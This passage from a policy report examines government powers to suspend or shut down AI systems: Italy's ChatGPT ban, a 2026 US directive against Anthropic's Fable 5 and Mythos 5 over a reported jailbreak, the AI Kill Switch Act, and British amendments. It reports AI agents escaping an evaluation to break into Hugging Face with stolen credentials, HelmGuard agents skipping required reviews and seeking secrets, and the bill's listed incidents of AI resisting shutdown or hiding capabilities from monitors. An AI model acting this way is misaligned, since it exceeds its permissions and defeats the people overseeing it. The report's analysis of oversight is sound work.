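- Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, rose by 52 points on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week. Google measures searches relative to other searches in the same country and period, so this does not mean that half of Italians looked for a VPN.
- Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the Tor anonymity network and harder to block, rose by about 9% over the week. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed.

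The searches returned to normal within a few days, perhaps because people had found a way to reach ChatGPT or had given up. They also can't show whether people opposed the order. Someone might have agreed that OpenAI had mishandled personal data and still needed ChatGPT for work. Others may have objected to the ban but not known how to get around it, or worked for one of the many organisations that forbid VPNs on their computers.

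GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, also stayed available, so developers had a substitute. The Italian figures are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a suspension now. Many more people have built AI into their work since 2023, but they also have more products to switch to.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed. Fable 5 was available to developers and paying subscribers, while Mythos 5 went only to selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*.

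According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time that Friday. The letter cited national security powers and ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available, including Claude Opus 4.8.

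Export controls normally restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad, and the US government had used them to keep advanced chips out of other countries. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the Commerce Department's directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. A US official confirmed that the department had issued the directive.

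The directive "did not order a general public shutdown", as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, and it did not cover American customers. Anthropic cut off American customers anyway because it had no quick way to separate them from everyone else. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner inside the country access to controlled technology can count as an export, so blocking connections from abroad, much as OpenAI had blocked Italy, would have missed a French engineer working in Boston. It would also have cut off an American on holiday in Rome.

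Sorting customers by nationality would have been difficult because an email address or a payment card does not prove citizenship. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* cites Dean Ball, a former White House official, on how far the ban on foreign nationals could reach, and suggests that users might have to prove their citizenship. Business customers made the problem harder because many companies connect Anthropic's models to their own tools, which send requests automatically on behalf of staff, contractors or clients. Anthropic would have had to rely on each company to know the nationality of everyone who could use those tools.

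According to Anthropic, the directive came late on a Friday afternoon and required immediate compliance. With a few weeks to comply, the company might have been able to keep serving some organisations that could show that only Americans had access. Anthropic also asked Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, to withdraw both models in every region, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Indian Express.

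Fable 5 was shut down everywhere, so users had no obvious way around the order. In Italy, by contrast, users could keep their access by disguising their location. The total shutdown made the order easier to enforce, but it also disrupted Americans, whom the order did not mention.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objections

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Chow (2026) gives the same reason in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, a South China Morning Post report, writing that officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards.

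Anthropic said that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

Anthropic's case that the order was disproportionate has three main parts:

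- The jailbreak was narrow. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and testers had not found one in thousands of hours of trying.
- No developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks at present. Anthropic therefore tried to make successful attacks narrow or expensive, and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect and stop them.
- If a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no company could release a new frontier model.

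The third argument is the strongest because it does not depend on how serious this jailbreak was. If every model has such weaknesses, a rule against them would ban every model, and the government had not said why it was enforcing that rule only against Anthropic. But the argument holds only if the narrow jailbreak was the government's whole reason. Officials may have had evidence they did not want to share, and Anthropic said only that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the directive.

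The other two arguments rely more on Anthropic's word. A company with a new product to sell has an interest in calling a flaw minor. Testers found no universal jailbreak before launch, but someone may have found one afterwards, when many more people were trying. Anthropic also said that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards. This makes it harder to argue that the company hid the model from officials, but it does not show that they approved its release.

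The comparison with GPT-5.5 supports Anthropic in one respect. If a rival's model could find the same flaws, suspending Fable 5 would not have kept that ability from anyone. But the technique may have unlocked more than the demonstration showed, and a regulator might reasonably want to suspend the model while experts checked. That would justify a short suspension better than an open-ended one.

Anthropic opposed this use of the power but supported the power in principle. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Only days earlier, according to The Indian Express, it had publicly called for stronger oversight, including a way to block models that pose catastrophic risks.

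By Anthropic's account, the directive did poorly on transparency. The Garante had also acted first and heard from the company later, but it announced its reasons the next day and its conditions within two weeks. The US government could have described the type of danger and what Anthropic had to fix without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

### Customers, developers and security teams

Businesses that had connected Fable 5 to their own systems faced an interruption even if all their staff were American. The National Law Review advised them to find and then disable or redirect every tool that called either model, including tools that automatically switch to the newest version. It warned that even after access returned, the government could restrict future models in the same way.

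The disruption was smaller than it could have been because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few people could have come to depend on it, and customers could go back to an older Claude model or use a competitor's. The same order against a model that companies had used for a year would have tested public tolerance much more.

The software developer Simon Willison introduced Anthropic's statement on his blog the next day with "Well this is nuts" (Willison 2026). His reaction is understandable, since a government had effectively withdrawn a commercial product over a weekend without publishing its evidence. But developers use these models heavily, so his view may not be typical.

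The order may have helped security in some ways, but it also harmed it. Mythos 5 was meant partly for people who protect computer systems, and they lost access too. Anthropic argued that defenders every day use the ability shown in the disputed demonstration, which was finding and fixing flaws in code. Attackers can use the same ability to find flaws and exploit them. A regulator therefore has to estimate whether a suspension would hurt attackers or defenders more, and an order covering all foreign nationals does not distinguish between the two.

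Rival developers stood to gain in the short term because their models stayed on sale. But they had reason to worry, since Anthropic's argument about narrow jailbreaks applied to their products too.

European firms were already nervous about an American kill switch, and the directive showed that the threat was real. Foreign customers could do nothing to satisfy it, because it applied to them for being foreign, not for their conduct. The AI Kill Switch Act followed in Congress about six weeks later, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

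Comments from a blogger, a former official and a law firm, and two polls from the same weeks, can't show what the public thought of the directive. The AI Policy Institute finished its off-switch poll the day before the directive, and Verasight's July poll asked about the power to block a risky system rather than its use against Anthropic.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had already fallen out with the US government when the directive arrived. According to The Indian Express, the company had refused earlier in 2026 to let the government use its technology for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government then put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist, due to take effect later in the year. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) also notes that the restrictions came after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

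This history makes it natural to suspect that officials were punishing the company. The secrecy around the evidence and Anthropic's claim that rival models could do the same thing add to the suspicion.

There are also reasons to doubt that the directive was retaliation. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issued it three days after a launch that gave officials a new capability to worry about. It left Anthropic's other models alone, which would be odd if the aim was to do as much damage as possible. Anthropic publicly called the order a misunderstanding, though a company trying to get its product back has good reason to be polite. On this evidence, retaliation is possible but unproven.

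Even an unfounded suspicion could make people distrust the next order, including one against a system that really is dangerous.

### How access returned

Zafar reported on 1 July that Anthropic was restoring access to both models as the Commerce Department lifted the export controls. The interruption had lasted a little under three weeks, compared with about four weeks in Italy. According to Zafar, the department had never explained the controls, even to Anthropic.

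Italian users could read the conditions OpenAI had to meet and see some of the results when they logged back in, such as the new notice and the question about their age. Fable 5's users had no comparable list, so they could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed a dangerous flaw, officials had decided the flaw was minor after all, or the two sides had reached some other agreement.

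## How lawmakers and ministers have responded

The US government stopped Fable 5 with export controls. Six weeks later, two members of Congress proposed a shutdown power specifically for AI. British lawmakers have proposed similar powers twice in 2026. Ministers have accepted neither proposal, even though nearly nine in ten British adults think regulators should be able to stop harmful AI products.

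### Which systems the American bill covers

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill sets two main tests, one for AI systems and one for companies. A system qualifies if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. A company qualifies if it operates such a system, or a product that contains one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

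The revenue test would leave out a company whose first large model is new, because the model would have earned nothing the year before. An established developer would already qualify through its older models, and the bill then appears to cover all its systems above the computing threshold. That threshold depends on market prices, so if cloud computing gets cheaper, a model that qualifies today could drop below it without becoming less capable.

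Officials could close some of these gaps. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider, among other factors, how developers make their weights available. This matters because a company that only publishes an open-weight model for download might not count as offering it through a "hosted service".

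### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
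- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Examples of the fourth kind include a system that gets hold of its own weights, changes its safety restrictions without permission, or disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure.

The bill sets a high threshold for harm, so an ordinary malfunction that caused $90 million of damage would not meet the second condition. Its threshold for misbehaviour is very low, and almost any unintended goal could meet the fourth condition. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes AI agents at his company, HelmGuard, that changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and once tried to fetch secrets from live systems. An agent that skips a required review is arguably altering "operational rules" without permission, which is one of the bill's examples of lost control. If officials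 read the definition that way, they could find grounds for an order against almost any widely used system, limited mainly by the requirement that an order be proportionate.

The power is also narrower than its sponsors suggest. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident to have already happened. On Anthropic's account, the June directive responded to a demonstration that someone could get around Fable 5's safeguards, which would probably not have met any of the four conditions. The Commerce Department could therefore still have resorted to export controls even if the bill had been law.

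The break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified either. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Anadolu points out that the models broke out during an evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) adds that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. The government could argue that the red-teaming exclusion stopped applying once the models escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company would also have a good argument.

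Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would determine which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. However, the agency might not be able to settle which incidents count, because the bill's text lets it update the definitions of the companies and the technology but does not mention the definition of an incident.

### How an order would work

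Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users about the order and how it might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance, inspecting the company's premises if necessary.

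The bill would require every qualifying company to be able to stop a model from processing requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model or disabling one capability, but could decide against it. A company that can't disable one capability may have to withdraw the whole model, much as Anthropic cut off everyone in June.

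A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and the request would fail if no reply came. The order would stay in force throughout. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The court would be the only reviewer independent of the department that issued the order.

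After a hearing, fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue. A company earning $500 million a year from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not defy an order for long. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the larger fine would be about 15% of its revenue. It might accept that for a few days while it fought the order in court.

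The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report, and it exempts companies' confidential information from freedom of information laws. Users could therefore learn that a model was no longer available without learning why, as happened with Fable 5.

The government might hear of an emergency late, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centre operators to send a first notice within 24 hours, according to a Mondaq briefing.

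### The case for the American bill and the objections

Supporters argue that control over powerful AI should not depend on companies' goodwill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies building the most powerful models can shut them down when something goes wrong. Moran said AI should keep advancing, but people should remain able to control it. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* lists five organisations whose leaders endorsed the bill, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. These groups already campaign for stricter AI rules, so their endorsements are weak evidence of opinion in the industry.

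Steinhauser is right about the law, but the gap may be small in practice for hosted models, since Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every customer at short notice without any such requirement. A legal duty would matter more if companies began running models in ways that made them harder to stop, such as by deploying them as agents across many other companies' systems. The stronger argument for the bill may be that the government will act anyway, as it did in June, and without a dedicated law will use whatever powers it has.

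Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the fullest case against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He argues that the models that broke into Hugging Face did what OpenAI directed them to do, so the incident does not justify a government kill switch. OpenAI had prompted them to pursue advanced hacking, but it hadn't told them to attack another company, and Anadolu reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to do so. Thierer's better point is that the bill might not have covered the break-in, which is awkward if lawmakers wrote it in response.

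Thierer also doubts that the government could use the power fast enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He seems right about attacks that last minutes or hours, especially given the 15-day reporting period. An order would be more useful against a system that kept causing harm for days while its owner denied there was a problem.

He also objects that companies would treat the legal minimum as good enough and stop competing on safety, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". This is a reasonable worry about detailed safety standards, but the AI Kill Switch Act contains few of them. It mainly requires companies to be able to stop a system, and a company could hardly present that ability as proof that its model is safe.

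Reason compares AI to commercial drones, arguing that years of approvals and paperwork held back the American industry while China took over the market. Thierer says that American law does not govern Chinese AI systems, so the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. The comparison with drones is loose because the bill does not make companies wait for approval before releasing a model. The harm to developers would come later, if foreign customers avoided American models because Washington could switch them off. Some European firms already fear this, though the June directive gave them reason to without any new law. The bill applies regardless of where a company is based, so on paper it could cover a Chinese developer, but American officials would struggle to enforce an order on servers in China.

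The hardest objection to answer is that the power could be abused. Thierer calls a government kill switch over any information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if misused, and worries about free speech. In 2010 lawmakers abandoned a proposed "internet kill switch" for national emergencies partly for this reason. Stopping one AI model would restrict speech far less than cutting off the internet, because people could use other models. But the AI bill's safeguards are weak against a Secretary who acts in bad faith, because the Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred, can interpret "loss of control" broadly, and hears the first appeal. An end date and a prompt court hearing would reduce the danger without delaying the first order.

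TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that shutdown orders could interrupt businesses that rely on the models. The bill would have officials consider backup systems, earlier model versions and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they write the rules. It does not require drills, so the backups might not be tested until the first real order.

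### Where the American bill stands

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. After that, he would have to introduce it again. His position will be stronger then, because Democrats will set the House's agenda and, on 18 November, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post.

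Congress is also debating whether federal AI rules should override state ones. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced AI, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu would reject a bill that stops states from going further than federal rules. The AI Kill Switch Act does not override state safety rules, which may make it easier to pass as a separate bill.

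### Alex Sobel's amendment

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the 2018 security rules for essential services such as energy, transport, water and health, and extends them to data centres. It did not start as an AI bill. In February 2026, MPs on a committee proposed amendments about AI to the clause on reporting incidents, and the government asked them to withdraw the amendments. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records the government's reply that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming AI would give undue priority to one source of risk. The government preferred to manage AI risks mainly where people use the technology, with help from the AI Security Institute.

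In the spring, Sobel proposed a more drastic amendment. The text, UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. Eleven other MPs had signed it by early June: seven from Labour, two Conservatives (including George Freeman, a former science minister), one from Plaid Cymru and an independent.

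Under Sobel's proposal, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a "catastrophic risk". The term means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister could therefore act before a disaster, but only after a computer system had been compromised.

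| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What officials can stop | An AI system | An AI system or a whole data centre |
| What must have happened | One of four listed incidents | An AI-related security or operational failure that could lead to catastrophe |
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | One Secretary of State |
| Report to lawmakers | No deadline | Within seven days, and the minister must try to arrange a debate in both Houses |
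| Court | Federal appeals court | High Court, which can order compensation |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | Criminal offence |
| Regular drills | No | Yes |
| End date | None | None, but operators must investigate and fix the problem before restarting |

The clause provides for notice and a right to apply to the High Court only at a later step, when the minister closes premises or turns off systems because an operator has disobeyed an order or seems about to. Computer Weekly had reported more broadly that data centres would get as much notice as possible of a shutdown and could challenge it. The minister must give written notice of "the action taken", so the notice could arrive after the power was off. The clause gives an operator who obeyed the first order no special route to court, though ordinary judicial review might still be available.

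Sobel's supporters also slightly overstated what the amendment would do. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said it would help if the government believed that somebody was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. But the amendment covers only emergencies involving an AI system that is "used or deployed", which it defines as available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A secret system still in development would probably fall outside that definition. The amendment fits Miotti's other example better, a British data centre that criminals are using to launch cyber attacks.

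The Commons debated the bill's remaining stages on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy to reduce Britain's dependence on foreign technology. Sobel's power evidently did not become part of the bill, since a peer proposed a similar one in the House of Lords a few months later.

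### "Britain cannot simply turn AI off"

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, made his proposal in September, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their AI agents had attacked other companies' systems. According to ITPro, he called the power a "vital safety net" that would stop a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure. The government resisted the proposal, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

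The government's reply is true but does not quite address the proposal, because nobody had proposed a way to turn off all AI. A minister could order one data centre in Britain to stop running one system, and it would stop there. The government's point is stronger if it means that the same system could keep running in another country and still reach British users or attack British networks.

Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* goes further and argues that a kill switch can work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. That seems too strong. Italy got OpenAI to block ChatGPT for Italian users without consulting anyone else. Stopping a model everywhere would require international agreement, but that is a much bigger aim than keeping it out of one country's hospitals and power stations.

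*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Such a power might cut off certain users or organisations without shutting down the data centre. It would also suit Britain because the country mostly uses foreign models, and access is the part it can control.

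The existing bill may already allow a minister to order a dangerous AI system to be disconnected. According to Mondaq's briefing, it lets a minister direct regulated organisations to take steps against national security risks, and these directions override other legal requirements. If that power covers disconnection, the amendments would mainly have added measures to make a shutdown workable and accountable, such as the equipment, the drills, the report to Parliament and compensation.

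Sobel, meanwhile, turned to a separate bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that ControlAI drafted it and that it would ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could seriously damage national security by preventing the authorities from doing their job. Because it would ban a future kind of AI, the bill is closer to a pause than to an emergency power. Its second reading, the first main debate, was due on 13 November. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law without government backing.

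### The government's own clause

On 19 October the government put forward its own amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under a law) and consultation with industry would follow.

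Accounts of the clause differ in emphasis. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and make them run tests themselves, with sanctions for those that refuse. Miller describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. These could be parts of the same arrangement, in which an incident triggers inspections and tests to find out what happened. Smith opposes the clause and emphasises the reach of the powers, while Miller wants them to go further.

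None of these accounts describes a power to switch off an AI system. The government responded to demands for a kill switch with a much milder power to investigate. But an emergency order has to start with an investigation, and a minister with no right to question an AI company might learn of an escape from the press, as the European Commission did.

The clause could reach foreign developers through their customers. The bill lets regulators designate "critical suppliers", businesses that an essential service depends on. Smith explains that if an energy company uses an AI model, the model and its developer could both come under the bill. This could apply even to an open-weight model, whose developer may not know who is using it. If ministers' power to give national security directions also covered critical suppliers, they might eventually be able to order a foreign developer to restrict a model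 without any new kill switch, though the developer might not obey.

Smith complained that the government had introduced the clause so late that one Monday in October would probably be the only real chance to scrutinise it. MPs did debate the bill again in late November, after the Lords had added the AI provision, when it had not yet become law. But Miller reports that when Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister in that debate for an example of an incident the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

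Miller's own complaint is that the clause applies only after an incident. The HelmGuard agent that went looking for secrets caused no incident, so a company could choose not to disclose a similar near miss. Regulators who wait for incidents may miss warnings that a shutdown is necessary.

### Why officials hesitate

Officials do not seem to object to regulating AI in general. Most local American officials in both parties supported it in the 2023 survey, but they would never have to order a shutdown. A minister who had to order one would face several problems that survey questions about harmful products leave out.

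The first is where the models run. The American bill gives orders to companies, and many of the largest developers are American, so the government can inspect their offices and fine them. Britain's position is weaker because, as Smith points out, it has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. The British amendments therefore targeted data centres, which ministers can reach, but a system that attacks Britain may be running elsewhere. According to ITPro, Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, said that a kill switch was necessary but "only solves half the problem", because dependence on foreign suppliers gives other countries a kill switch over Britain. Boost has a commercial interest in selling a British alternative, but the MPs who voted against a strategy on foreign technology did leave that dependence unaddressed.

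Shutting down a data centre would also hurt people who have nothing to do with the AI system. Mondaq's briefing warns that when a data centre serves banks or large cloud companies, an outage affects far more than that building. The same site might host a dangerous agent and a hospital's appointment system. Miller writes that after recent cyber attacks, Marks & Spencer couldn't take online orders for weeks and lost around £300 million in profit, while Jaguar Land Rover's factories closed for more than a month and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the company and its suppliers. A minister's mistaken shutdown order could cause similar losses.

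Stopping only the AI system would avoid most of this damage, and Sobel's amendment allowed for that. But essential services increasingly use AI, and so do the people who defend them. Smith gives the example of researchers who used OpenAI's tools in October to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. An order against a model used this way could leave defenders worse off, as the loss of Mythos 5 did in June.

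The proposals differ on who pays for a wrong order. Under Sobel's amendment the High Court could award compensation, and the minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within a week. The American bill provides no compensation, so a company that won in court might never recover the business it had lost. Compensation is fairer to companies, but it could make a minister more reluctant to act on uncertain evidence. She also faces a choice that survey respondents rarely do. She would share the blame with the developer if she waited and the system caused a disaster, but she would bear almost all of it if she acted and the danger turned out to be minor.

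Ministers also worry about losing investment and access to new models. Private investors have committed £45 billion to British data centres since July 2024, according to Mondaq's briefing, and some might hesitate if a minister could close a site. Smith blames regulatory friction for delays to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no general AI law when companies made those decisions, so a kill switch can't explain the British delays. The EU has a general AI law, and its rate was only four percentage points higher.

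The public may be less worried about this than ministers are, since just over half of Britons in the Politico poll would accept falling behind on AI for the sake of safety. But ministers have to deal with the companies directly, and a developer that dislikes a new power can launch its next model elsewhere first.
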